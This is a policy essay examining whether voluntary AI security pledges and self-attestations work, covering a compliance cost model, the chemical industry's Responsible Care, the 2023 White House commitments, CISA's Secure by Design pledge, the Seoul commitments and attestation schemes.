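Suppose a company has signed a pledge to put a control in place. The control costs *c* and brings the company a private benefit *m*, for example by making theft less likely. If the company skips the control, there is a chance *q* that someone discovers the broken promise. Discovery would cost the company a loss *L* in contracts, fines and embarrassment. Keeping the promise is worth *m* − *c* to the company, and breaking it is worth −*qL* on average. So the company keeps its promise when

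*m* + *qL* > *c*

Suppose *c* = 10, *m* = 4 and *L* = 50, in millions of dollars. These numbers, and the others in the model, are invented. Without a penalty, the control loses the company $6 million, so the company keeps its promise only if the expected penalty is larger than that. The chance of discovery, *q*, therefore has to exceed 6/50, or 0.12. At a 5% chance the expected penalty is $2.5 million and the company breaks its promise, but it keeps the promise at 15%, where the expected penalty is $7.5 million.

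If *m* were 11, the company would install the control without a pledge, as it probably would with basic measures such as multifactor login. Pledges matter for controls that cost a company more than they return to it. Many of the stricter protections for weights probably fall into this group, because a theft would harm many people besides the developer.

A penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery only if it is much heavier. At *q* = 0.05, *L* would have to exceed 120. It may be easier to raise *q*, which depends on whether someone looks, whether they find the problem, and whether other people agree that it breaks the promise.

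Suppose an outside inspector visits half of the signatories each year and finds a missing control 60% of the time. Under the White House pledge of 2023, a company with 900 people on its access list can argue that all 900 jobs require access, so suppose outsiders agree that there was a breach in only one case out of five. Then *q*, the chance that a breach is found and recognized as one, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is too low. A numbered requirement with a fixed access list and a review date might raise agreement to 90% and *q* to 0.27. But precise wording is not enough by itself. If nobody inspects and the only risk is a 5% chance of a leak to the press, *q* falls to 0.045 even with 90% agreement.

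*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) gives similar advice, based on the text of the actual pledges. It recommends that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion, and that the public be able to verify it. It also found that some promises suited some signatories badly. For example, companies that largely don't develop models promised to better protect model weights.

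Managers often don't make the calculation that the formula describes. *Motivating Management* (2005) argues that companies respond far more to the legal risk they perceive than to the actual risk. It also cites a study of nursing homes by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai, which found almost no correlation between how well homes complied and how certain or severe they thought punishment would be. Shame, pressure from neighbours and a belief that the rules are legitimate also affect behaviour, so some companies will keep a promise that nobody checks. The formula is more useful for predicting what reluctant companies will do, and a baseline has to work for those companies.

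### Weak companies have more reason to sign

Signing itself brings a benefit, *b*, such as a better reputation or the avoidance of a new law. This benefit may be larger for a company with weak security than for one with strong security, because the weak company has more to hide. Suppose *b* is 8 for the weak company and 3 for the strong one. The strong company has already done half the work, so its remaining cost is 5 instead of 10, while *m* and *L* stay as before. A company that neither signs nor installs the control gets 0.

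| Company and choice | Gain if *q* = 0.05 | Gain if *q* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, signs and breaks the promise | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak, signs and keeps it | 2 | 2 |
| Strong, signs and breaks the promise | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Strong, signs and keeps it | 2 | 2 |

With a 5% chance of discovery, the weak company does best by signing and doing nothing, and it gains more from the pledge than the strong company does. With a 15% chance, the weak company does better by installing the control. The strong company keeps its promise in both cases, but when discovery is unlikely, a customer who sees both names on the list can't tell which company has kept its promise.

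Economists call it *adverse selection* when a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want. A related problem is *moral hazard*, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects it from criticism. Screening applicants can help with adverse selection. The Environmental Law Institute's workshop record *Beyond Compliance* (2001) describes Performance Track, a US government programme that admitted only companies with a strong record of compliance and required members to have measurable goals that went beyond the law. But a security baseline is meant to improve security at the weakest companies, and a pledge that turns them away does not help them.

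Other companies may not sign. If a pledge improves the whole industry's reputation or delays a law, a company that stays out benefits without contributing. Nash makes this point about trade associations, and observes that environmental codes have appeared mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. King and Lenox add that a very large company may support a collective effort even while others free ride, because so much of the industry's reputation is its own. Free riding should therefore be less of a problem among the few frontier developers than among the thousands of companies that build products on their models.

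Laggards also may not follow the leaders. *Beyond Compliance* reports work by King and colleagues on ISO 9000, a standard for quality management. When the first companies in an industry to adopt it had poor quality, other companies were less likely to adopt it. The researchers were surprised to find a similar effect when the first adopters had especially high quality, and they could not explain it. A pledge signed only by the best-defended AI companies might therefore discourage others from signing, although nobody has shown this for security.

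### What Responsible Care achieved

King and Lenox tested these ideas on the chemical industry. Responsible Care was compulsory for members of the trade association and had more than 100 management practices, but it let each company decide what results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

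The study used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict, so that large plants weren't rated worse just for their size. The number of participating companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

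Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar companies or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. Larger and better-known companies, which had more reputation to protect, were also more likely to be members. The higher membership among dirtier companies fits adverse selection, but polluters did not rush to join after the programme began. Companies that joined later looked much like existing members.

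Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where a typical company's yearly change varied by about 0.4, but it was statistically significant. It stopped being significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test had little data because it relied on only the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox concluded that the data showed no sign of a benefit to members and only weak evidence of harm.

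Compared with the years before 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of emissions reduction by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, and members by less than 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. An association that looked only at its own members' totals could have credited the programme with a trend that was stronger outside it. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might still deserve credit if it drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

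The study has weaknesses, but they don't make its result evidence that the pledge worked. Its models explain only a small part of the variation between companies. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may also have improved things the data didn't cover, such as emergency planning.

### Why other programmes did better

Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. After the accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It dealt with few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It was also backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a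 plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In the model's terms, inspections raised *q* and a possible shutdown made *L* very large.

ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, relies on weaker pressure. An outside auditor has to certify a facility, but the facility doesn't have to publish the findings. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They tried to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification, which is hard to rule out. The obvious difference from Responsible Care in the 1990s is that ISO 14001 requires an outside auditor.

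The same researchers later looked beyond one industry. Lenox and Nash compared adverse selection in four trade associations' programmes in a 2003 paper listed in EPA's *Journal Publications Details for Grant Number R827918*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, assess compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change.

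Responsible Care moved toward third-party verification. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the research, a defender of the programme replied that it now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo third-party checks, and claims a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. But these are the trade association's own figures and, like the industry totals of the 1990s, they have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the outside checks caused the fall.

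Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was weak only because US law made chemical companies report their emissions, whether or not they were members. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record shows how many people at each AI company can copy its weights, so a pledge on weight security could fail in the same way and no outsider could prove it.

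### Pledges or an early law

The best argument for pledges is that a law passed now might require the wrong thing. If a legislature required a particular defence against prompt injection today, companies could be forced to maintain it long after a better one appeared. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. Companies also know more about their own systems than officials do. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that a self-regulating industry suffers less from this lack of knowledge than a government does, although self-regulation has its own political problems. According to an account published by the FTC, antitrust officials accepted that they lacked both the resources and the expertise to fine-tune every market.

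Pledges are also quick to adopt, and a company can apply the same one in every country where it operates. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and eight more signed two months later, whereas NIST's security overlays were still mostly unwritten more than a year after the project began. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care by 2000. No single legislature could have reached that many countries, but adoption is a poor measure of success, given what King and Lenox found in the American version.

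The first argument against voluntary pledges is that they delay legislation. If companies sign a pledge to prevent regulation, there is no enforceable rule for as long as the pledge appears to be working. A trade association can also run a voluntary programme while lobbying against compulsory ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Bad Chemistry* (2015) accuses the chemical association of doing this on issues from baby bottles to the disclosure of fracking chemicals. The Union is a campaign group that opposes the association, but King and Lenox also note that the association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation.

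False reassurance may do more damage than delay. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Customers and officials who believe someone has dealt with a risk stop asking about it, which leaves them worse off than they would be without the pledge.

Free riding is also hard for an industry to fix itself. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care in Australia too. Members could punish one another, but antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. Pitofsky, in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, defends legitimate self-regulation but warns that it can let companies harm rivals they fear they can't beat in the market. If the largest AI developers wrote a security pledge and then punished a smaller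 company for breaking it, a court might well ask whether security was the real motive. An outside body would be better placed to impose the penalty.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the control. For defences against prompt injection, a pledge to test several methods and publish the results makes sense, because no one knows what a law should require. The case for waiting to regulate is much weaker for limits on who can copy model weights, because the methods are familiar and a company can easily break an unchecked promise without anyone noticing. The White House signatories promised to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so any company that isn't keeping them has good reason to hope that regulation never comes.

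## What companies did after they signed

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would protect the weights of their unreleased models. Ten months later, 68 software makers promised a US government agency that they would take steps such as shipping fewer products with default passwords. Neither pledge was binding, but the second was much clearer about what a signer had to do and by when. Comparing the two gives only a rough test of whether clearer wording leads to better conduct, because nobody measured the companies' security before they signed.

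### The White House commitments

The AI companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight commitments, two of which concern security.

In the third commitment, companies promised to keep unreleased weights in "an appropriately secure environment", to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme was to match the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. In the fourth, they promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through prizes or bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

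The two main rounds covered different models. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then released, and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of released models. The September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model, so it could cover a smaller company's new model even if that model was weaker than GPT-4. Neither text included criteria for judging whether a company had kept the promise, and the White House set up no way to monitor it.

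### Turning promises into yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out what companies did after signing. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Three indicators for weight security cover secure storage, insider threats and limits on access. Two for outside reporting of vulnerabilities cover whether a company set up a bounty or prize and whether it added AI systems to an existing bounty.

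A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks didn't count. For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship. They read company documents first, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and each had to give a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is decent but not high, since two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and how it applied to each company. A customer who checks the same evidence quickly won't judge it more reliably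 than the researchers did.

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, then Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to promote them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

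The average is slightly inflated. Companies automatically received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound if their flagship models don't generate either. These automatic points, together with a similar allowance for Palantir, make up about 35 of the 256 points the researchers awarded. Excluding them, companies earned about half of the remaining available points.

### Two averages for weight security

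Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. The paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir. A "no" in the table means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection from the company, which may still have had it.

| Company | Secure storage of weights | Insider-threat programme | Access limited by job | Score |
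|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% or 0% |
| The other ten | No | No | No | 0% |

In the detailed tables of the full version, Palantir gets all three points because, to the researchers' knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models, and this produces the 22.9% figure. In the text of the same paper, Palantir is among 11 companies that scored zero and no company got full marks, which fits the 17% figure. Wang and colleagues kept both figures in the version published in October 2025, which leaves out the tables that explain the gap.

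The lower figure is the better one to quote because it counts only the eight points, out of a possible 48, that companies earned from published evidence. The higher figure adds three points for a promise that Palantir had no occasion to keep. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives 17.8%. The overall average also differs slightly between the abstracts and results, from 52% to 54%, but none of these differences changes the finding that most signatories had published nothing to show that they protect model weights as they promised.

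### What a zero means

IBM, Cohere, Inflection and Meta all scored zero, but for quite different reasons. IBM sells security services to its customers but didn't clearly say that it used them when training its own Granite models. Cohere said that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it. The researchers did not count this as limiting access to weights, though Cohere may well have had that protection in place. Inflection restricted access to data and code but didn't mention weights. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started, so it may not have been doing so.

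Meta had less reason than OpenAI to spend money on guarding its model weights. The commitment protects weights only before release, and Meta has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Someone who stole them before release would gain a few weeks' head start on a model that was about to be free.

Companies can also have a good reason to withhold information, because a detailed account of how a developer guards its weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security. Apart from public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they had kept their commitments. But for each of the three weight-security points, at least one company had published enough to earn it. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without revealing which behaviour triggers an alert, so the need for secrecy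 justifies withholding details about weight security but not complete silence.

The points that companies did earn should be read with the same caution. OpenAI received one for describing an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic received one for describing an insider-threat programme in its safety policy. No outsider tested the service or the programme. The points were in effect grades for self-attestations, so a company that writes well about mediocre security could outscore one that has excellent security but discloses little about it.

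Wang and colleagues were also lenient about contradictions, giving a company the point for a useful step even if it did something else that worked against the same commitment. Some companies judged themselves even more leniently. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because anyone could already read that material.

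### Bug bounties that exclude the model

The 16 companies scored an average of only 34.4% on outside reporting, and eight scored zero. Secrecy can't explain these low scores, because a company that runs a bug bounty has to tell outsiders about it for it to work.

That average may be unfairly low. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta got half marks because they extended an existing bounty to AI instead of setting up a new one. Either approach seems to serve the purpose. If either were enough, eight of the 16 signatories would pass. Among those that would still fail, Apple expanded its bounty to cover the computing system behind its AI features but not the AI itself, and Salesforce didn't say whether its scheme covered its AI systems at all.

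The scoring was lenient about what a bounty has to cover. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies with the ...". Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, so someone who found a way to make one of their models help with a crime could not expect a reward for reporting it.

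Two informed sources disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept its promise on bounties. Transformer reported that the company's bounty excluded issues with its models, and treated this as a broken commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks and credited it with expanding the bounty to include model issues. The scheme might have changed in the five months between the two cut-off dates, but Wang and colleagues' paper cites a 2023 page from OpenAI.

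Outside researchers may also worry about being sued if they probe a model without clear permission. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Shayne Longpre and others that AI companies' policies on bounties and outside research were unclear and uneven. A promise not to take legal action against researchers acting in good faith might do more for security than a bounty, but Wang and colleagues didn't score companies on this because they found nothing that specific in the White House text.

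### Did the companies change after signing?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories. The six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the top six places. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for at most 6.7 of the 33.7 percentage points between the groups. The rest of the gap could reflect better practices, bigger budgets for writing reports, or commitments that suit companies that build frontier models.

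The first group of signatories also scored higher, averaging 69.0% against the September group's 44.6%. The first group's extra two months can't explain much of this gap, since both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This seems likely, and it weakens the case that the pledge raised their scores. If the White House first approached companies already doing most of what it wanted, they could have scored nearly as high in 2024 without a pledge.

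The study measures how much of each promise a company could support with public documents at the end of 2024. It can't show how much of that the company would have done anyway, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment and, in particular, what they changed.

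A few signatories have gone some way towards showing how they meet their commitments. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the steps it has taken. The list is self-reported, but outsiders can see which action is meant to satisfy which promise and dispute it. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing and watermarking, and less progress on outside reporting of vulnerabilities. Their own results broadly agree with hers.

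### A pledge with goals and a deadline

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its *Secure by Design Pledge* for software makers in May 2024. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services. It isn't specific to AI, although several large AI developers sell such software. The pledge sets seven goals and suggests how a company could demonstrate progress on each.

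| Goal | Evidence a company could publish |
|---|---|
| More use of multifactor login | Share of users who have it switched on |
| Fewer default passwords | Number of products that still have them |
| Fewer flaws of a whole type | Analysis of the causes of its flaws over time |
| More customers installing security updates | Share of customers on each version |
| A policy for outsiders who report flaws | The policy itself |
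| Better public records of known flaws | Complete entries for all its products |
| Better evidence for customers after a break-in | Its rules on which logs customers get and for how long |

Signers promise a "good-faith effort" over one year. If a company makes measurable progress on a goal, it should publicly document within that year how it did so. If it doesn't, CISA encourages it to explain privately what it tried and what got in the way.

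The fifth goal shows that a voluntary promise can be specific. Within a year, the company must publish a policy that permits the public to test its products, commits the company not to take legal action against anyone who follows the policy in good faith, provides a clear channel for reports and allows people to publish what they find. Anyone can read the policy and check for all four terms. The White House commitment on outside reporting has the same purpose, but two sets of informed readers disagreed on whether OpenAI had met it.

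Most of the other goals give companies more discretion. A company can choose which products to start with, which type of flaw to reduce and how to report the result. For some goals, a blog post is enough. Raising the share of customers using multifactor login from 20% to 21% would count as measurable progress, as would raising it to 90%. The pledge shows whether a company is improving but doesn't set the minimum level that a security baseline needs.

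### What the software makers reported

Companies joined the pledge quickly at first. CISA announced 68 signers on the first day, and there were 248 about six months later. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Bright Defense, put the number at 367 in June 2026. If that is right, about 30 companies a month joined in the first six months and about six a month after that.

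Some signers reported concrete changes. In The Record's interview *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Cable, who helped run the programme, pointed to wider use of multifactor login at Microsoft, safer coding methods at Google, and a new requirement at Fortinet that customers receive security updates automatically. Microsoft also promised to publish records of all vulnerabilities in its cloud products, which went beyond the pledge. Snowflake, which stores large databases for its customers, announced that by November 2025 it would block password-only logins.

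Cloudflare's *Demonstrating reduction of vulnerability classes* describes the kind of change the third goal is meant to encourage. Over six months, its security team added rules that scan new code before it joins the main product. The rules look for passwords or keys left in the code and for injection flaws, which let an attacker enter text that the software runs as a command. Blocking these mistakes at this stage prevents flaws that nobody has found yet, which is better than repairing them one at a time.

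These are useful steps, but few companies documented them. At the six-month mark, Cable counted "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports and said that they exceeded his expectations. By June 2025 the first 68 signers had all passed their one-year deadline, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from ten companies. The list was incomplete, since it omitted Google, for example, whose work Cable had praised. Still, most signers probably hadn't published a report within a year, because more of them would likely have sent CISA the link if they had.

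### Nobody checked the reports

CISA says it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". Cable told The Record that the agency didn't want to both organise the pledge and judge who had kept it. It planned to find a civil-society organisation that could give an independent view. It also planned the web page of progress reports, reasoning that people would notice if a company was missing because it had nothing to show.

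CISA decided not to remove companies that did nothing. Cable argued that the public should be able to see who had signed and failed to follow through. This is reasonable if customers compare the list of signers with the list of reports. A customer who looks only at the list of signers will see 367 names, with nothing to distinguish Microsoft from a company that did nothing after signing.

CISA could check some goals itself. Records of known software flaws are public, so anyone can count how often a company records the type of mistake behind each flaw. Cable said that CISA was tracking this internally and intended to publish reports. He said there was no single source of data on default passwords or reductions in whole types of flaw, so the agency had to rely on what companies wrote.

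### Looking for an effect

No published study appears to compare signers of CISA's pledge with similar companies that didn't sign. The available evidence is less direct, and most of it is a reason to be cautious about crediting the pledge.

The signers were not a typical group. Resilient Cyber's *A Digital Scouts Honor* notes that many of the first companies to sign, such as Bugcrowd and Qualys, sell security products, so they gain customers when other software makers take security more seriously. In CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge*, Cisco's security chief said that the pledge underscored practices the company was already advancing. Snyk (2025), another security company, said when it joined that the pledge matched principles it had held from the start. Heavier polluters had been more likely to be members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme,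 whereas CISA's pledge seems to have attracted at least some companies that had little left to do.

Practices were also improving elsewhere. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) tracked the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, the DAX. In 2023, 20 gave outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, through a formal programme or a standard contact file on their website. By January 2025, 37 did. Few of these companies are the kind of software maker CISA had in mind. New European rules were on the way, and the researchers had also contacted the companies about the subject, though they have no proof that their messages made a difference.

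Even if CISA's signers had improved from 50% to 92.5% in under two years, that would prove little about the pledge's effect without a comparison group, as with Responsible Care. The data for such a comparison already exists for public records of flaws, and a competent graduate student could probably do it in a few months.

CISA's industry-wide figures are discouraging. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes the agency's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which include the pledge's first year. In CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, 41.5% of entries belong to types of mistake that have been among the most common nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types would have met a 2007 definition of "unforgivable". Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered,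 and notes that the review doesn't explain why.

That conclusion is fair for the industry but doesn't show that the pledge failed. The catalogue includes products from companies that never signed, and attackers often exploit code that is years old. Rewriting a large product in a safer programming language can take several years. CISA also warns that the number of reported flaws may rise at first when a company starts looking for them properly, so customers who judge signers by that number might penalize the honest ones.

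### The pledge after its founders left

The two officials who led the wider Secure by Design initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025 under the Trump administration's resignation offer, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CSO Online's *Secure by Design is likely dead at CISA* (2025) described the campaign as likely to end. According to TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign*, acting director Bridget Bean said that CISA remained committed to the principles and still urged companies to build secure products, but that its approach would "evolve". The article also quoted a person close to the project who thought companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again.

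The initiative continued, at least formally, and in January 2026 the pledge's web page still invited companies to join. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a senior CISA official presented new advice in July as support for the Secure by Design initiative. CISA's new strategy, released on 26 October, includes plans for guidance on software security based on data, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

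A voluntary pledge depends on its organiser more than a law does. CISA arranged the monthly meetings where signers compared methods, which Cable said drew about 150 people each. In late 2024 the agency was planning to make the pledge stricter in its second year by requiring companies to eliminate some named bad practices, but in January 2026 the pledge page still listed the original seven goals.

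CISA now relies more on buyers to press suppliers for better security. Its guidance suggests that customers make security a condition of the contract and ask suppliers which types of flaw they have eliminated, whether strong login protection is on by default, and whether security logs cost extra. This could work for a bank or a government department, but consumers and small businesses are in no position to negotiate. Help Net Security notes that CISA acknowledges these groups still carry too much of the security burden.

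### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies signed a different kind of pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Unlike the White House pledge, the Seoul commitments had signatories from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

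Wang and colleagues count eight commitments under three headings: managing risk, being accountable for safe development, and being open with outsiders. Transformer reported that the core promise was for each company to produce a safety framework, such as a responsible scaling policy.

Part of this promise is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all have, and all four have said something about security. METR counted 11 companies whose policies include measures to protect model weights. Even if all 11 signed in Seoul, five of the 16 signatories would be missing from METR's count. But publication shows only that a company has written down its rules. Each company decides how strict its rules are, so one that promises little can more easily keep its word.

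The frameworks are more specific about security than the White House text. Google DeepMind names security levels based on RAND's scale, and xAI has described the attacker it expects to stop, so an outsider would have something to test. None of the four has published the results of an outside inspection against its stated level, so the frameworks have the same weakness as the reports to CISA.

### When a company rewrites its promise

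A company that writes its own framework can also change it, as Google DeepMind did when it raised its security requirement for some models in April 2026. Anthropic made the most consequential change. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped this promise and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Semafor's headline, the reason was to avoid slowing development. The new policy relies more on publishing roadmaps of the company's goals and reports on its models' risks.

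The argument from competition has some force. If one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. A promise to stop regardless of what others do might then make the world less safe, and a company that has come to believe this should say so openly instead of quietly ignoring its policy. The White House and CISA pledges have no equivalent of a public rewrite, so a signatory that loses interest can just stop mentioning them.

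But the argument is weaker for security than for a pause in development, because a developer with poor security may lose its model to the competitors it is racing. Yet Anthropic says only that it hopes and expects to protect itself against most attackers. A customer would find that statement much harder to enforce than a requirement, because a breach would be much harder to prove.

Rewriting a safety policy also affects the evidence for older promises. The insider-threat programme in Anthropic's policy earned the company one of the eight points for weight security that rested on published evidence. The programme may still be as strong as it was before the rewrite, but anyone repeating the study would have to look for the evidence again. Wang and colleagues scored documents as they stood at the end of 2024, so customers who use those scores today are relying partly on policies that no longer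 apply.

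## Self-attestation: the case for it and its limits

A self-attestation describes what a company does today, so it is harder to take back than a pledge about the future, which the company can rewrite, as Anthropic did. Governments have collected self-attestations for years, mostly from sellers of ordinary software and defence equipment. Few of these schemes involve AI, but they provide evidence that is missing from AI companies' pledges, because assessors sometimes went back and checked what a company had claimed.

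### Who signs, and to what

The US government's form for software suppliers is a good example because it is short and public. Under CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), a supplier normally had to sign the form before a federal agency could use its software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders got into government networks through a supplier's software update.

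The chief executive, or another employee with the authority to bind the company, signs a statement that the company "presently makes consistent use" of a list of practices, such as multifactor login for developers, separate environments for building software and automated checks for flaws. The company also agrees to tell the agencies if it stops. Until it gives that notice, the attestation also covers future versions of the product.

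A company that signs the attestation doesn't have to attach evidence. It can instead submit a report from an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company needs to sign.

The wording leaves the signer a lot of room. The statement is true "to the best of my knowledge", the company encrypts sensitive data "to the extent practicable and based on risk", and it tracks where its code comes from "to the greatest extent feasible". An executive could sign most of this without consulting an engineer and still not be lying. The form warns that wilfully false or misleading information may be a federal crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a sentence with so many qualifications was wilfully false.

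Three other schemes work similarly. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers US defence contractors. Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic protections. STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry for AI services.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the company | What the company hands over | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software form | Chief executive or authorised employee | A signed form | Nobody, unless an agency asks questions |
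| CMMC self-assessment | A senior official | A score or result | Government assessors, in some cases |
| Cyber Essentials (basic) | The board | Answers and supporting documents | An outside certifier, on paper |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company | A public questionnaire | Customers; optionally, a language model |

### The case for taking a company's word

Self-attestation takes each supplier little time. CISA estimated that the software form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the time to gather the information. A ten-person company can spare that, but it might miss a customer deadline if it had to host an outside team for a week. Self-attestation is also faster across many suppliers, because a thousand can sign in the same week, while assessors have to work through them one at a time.

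Low cost should help small companies take part, and in Cyber Essentials it does to some extent. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, reports that organisations with fewer than 50 staff hold 69% of the basic certificates. But only 0.2% of British businesses with fewer than ten staff have one, compared with 31% of those with at least 250. The most common main reason for getting certified was that a government contract required it, so even when a scheme is cheap, most small companies still need a customer to require certification.

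The best argument for self-attestation by AI developers is probably that it doesn't require them to show their security measures to anyone new. Anyone who learns exactly how a company guards its model weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. The US government had a similar concern in its software scheme, where agencies had to make sure that outside assessors' reports were not made public. This is a good reason to limit what an auditor sees and takes away, but a weaker reason to have no auditor, because developers already trust some contractors and cloud suppliers with sensitive access.

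Signing also makes someone responsible. An executive who must sign a claim has a reason to ask the security team whether it is true. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 86% of Cyber Essentials users said that the scheme had improved senior managers' understanding of cyber risks. This is self-reported, but plausible. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" gives executives a reason not to ask, since the less they know, the less they have to contradict what they signed.

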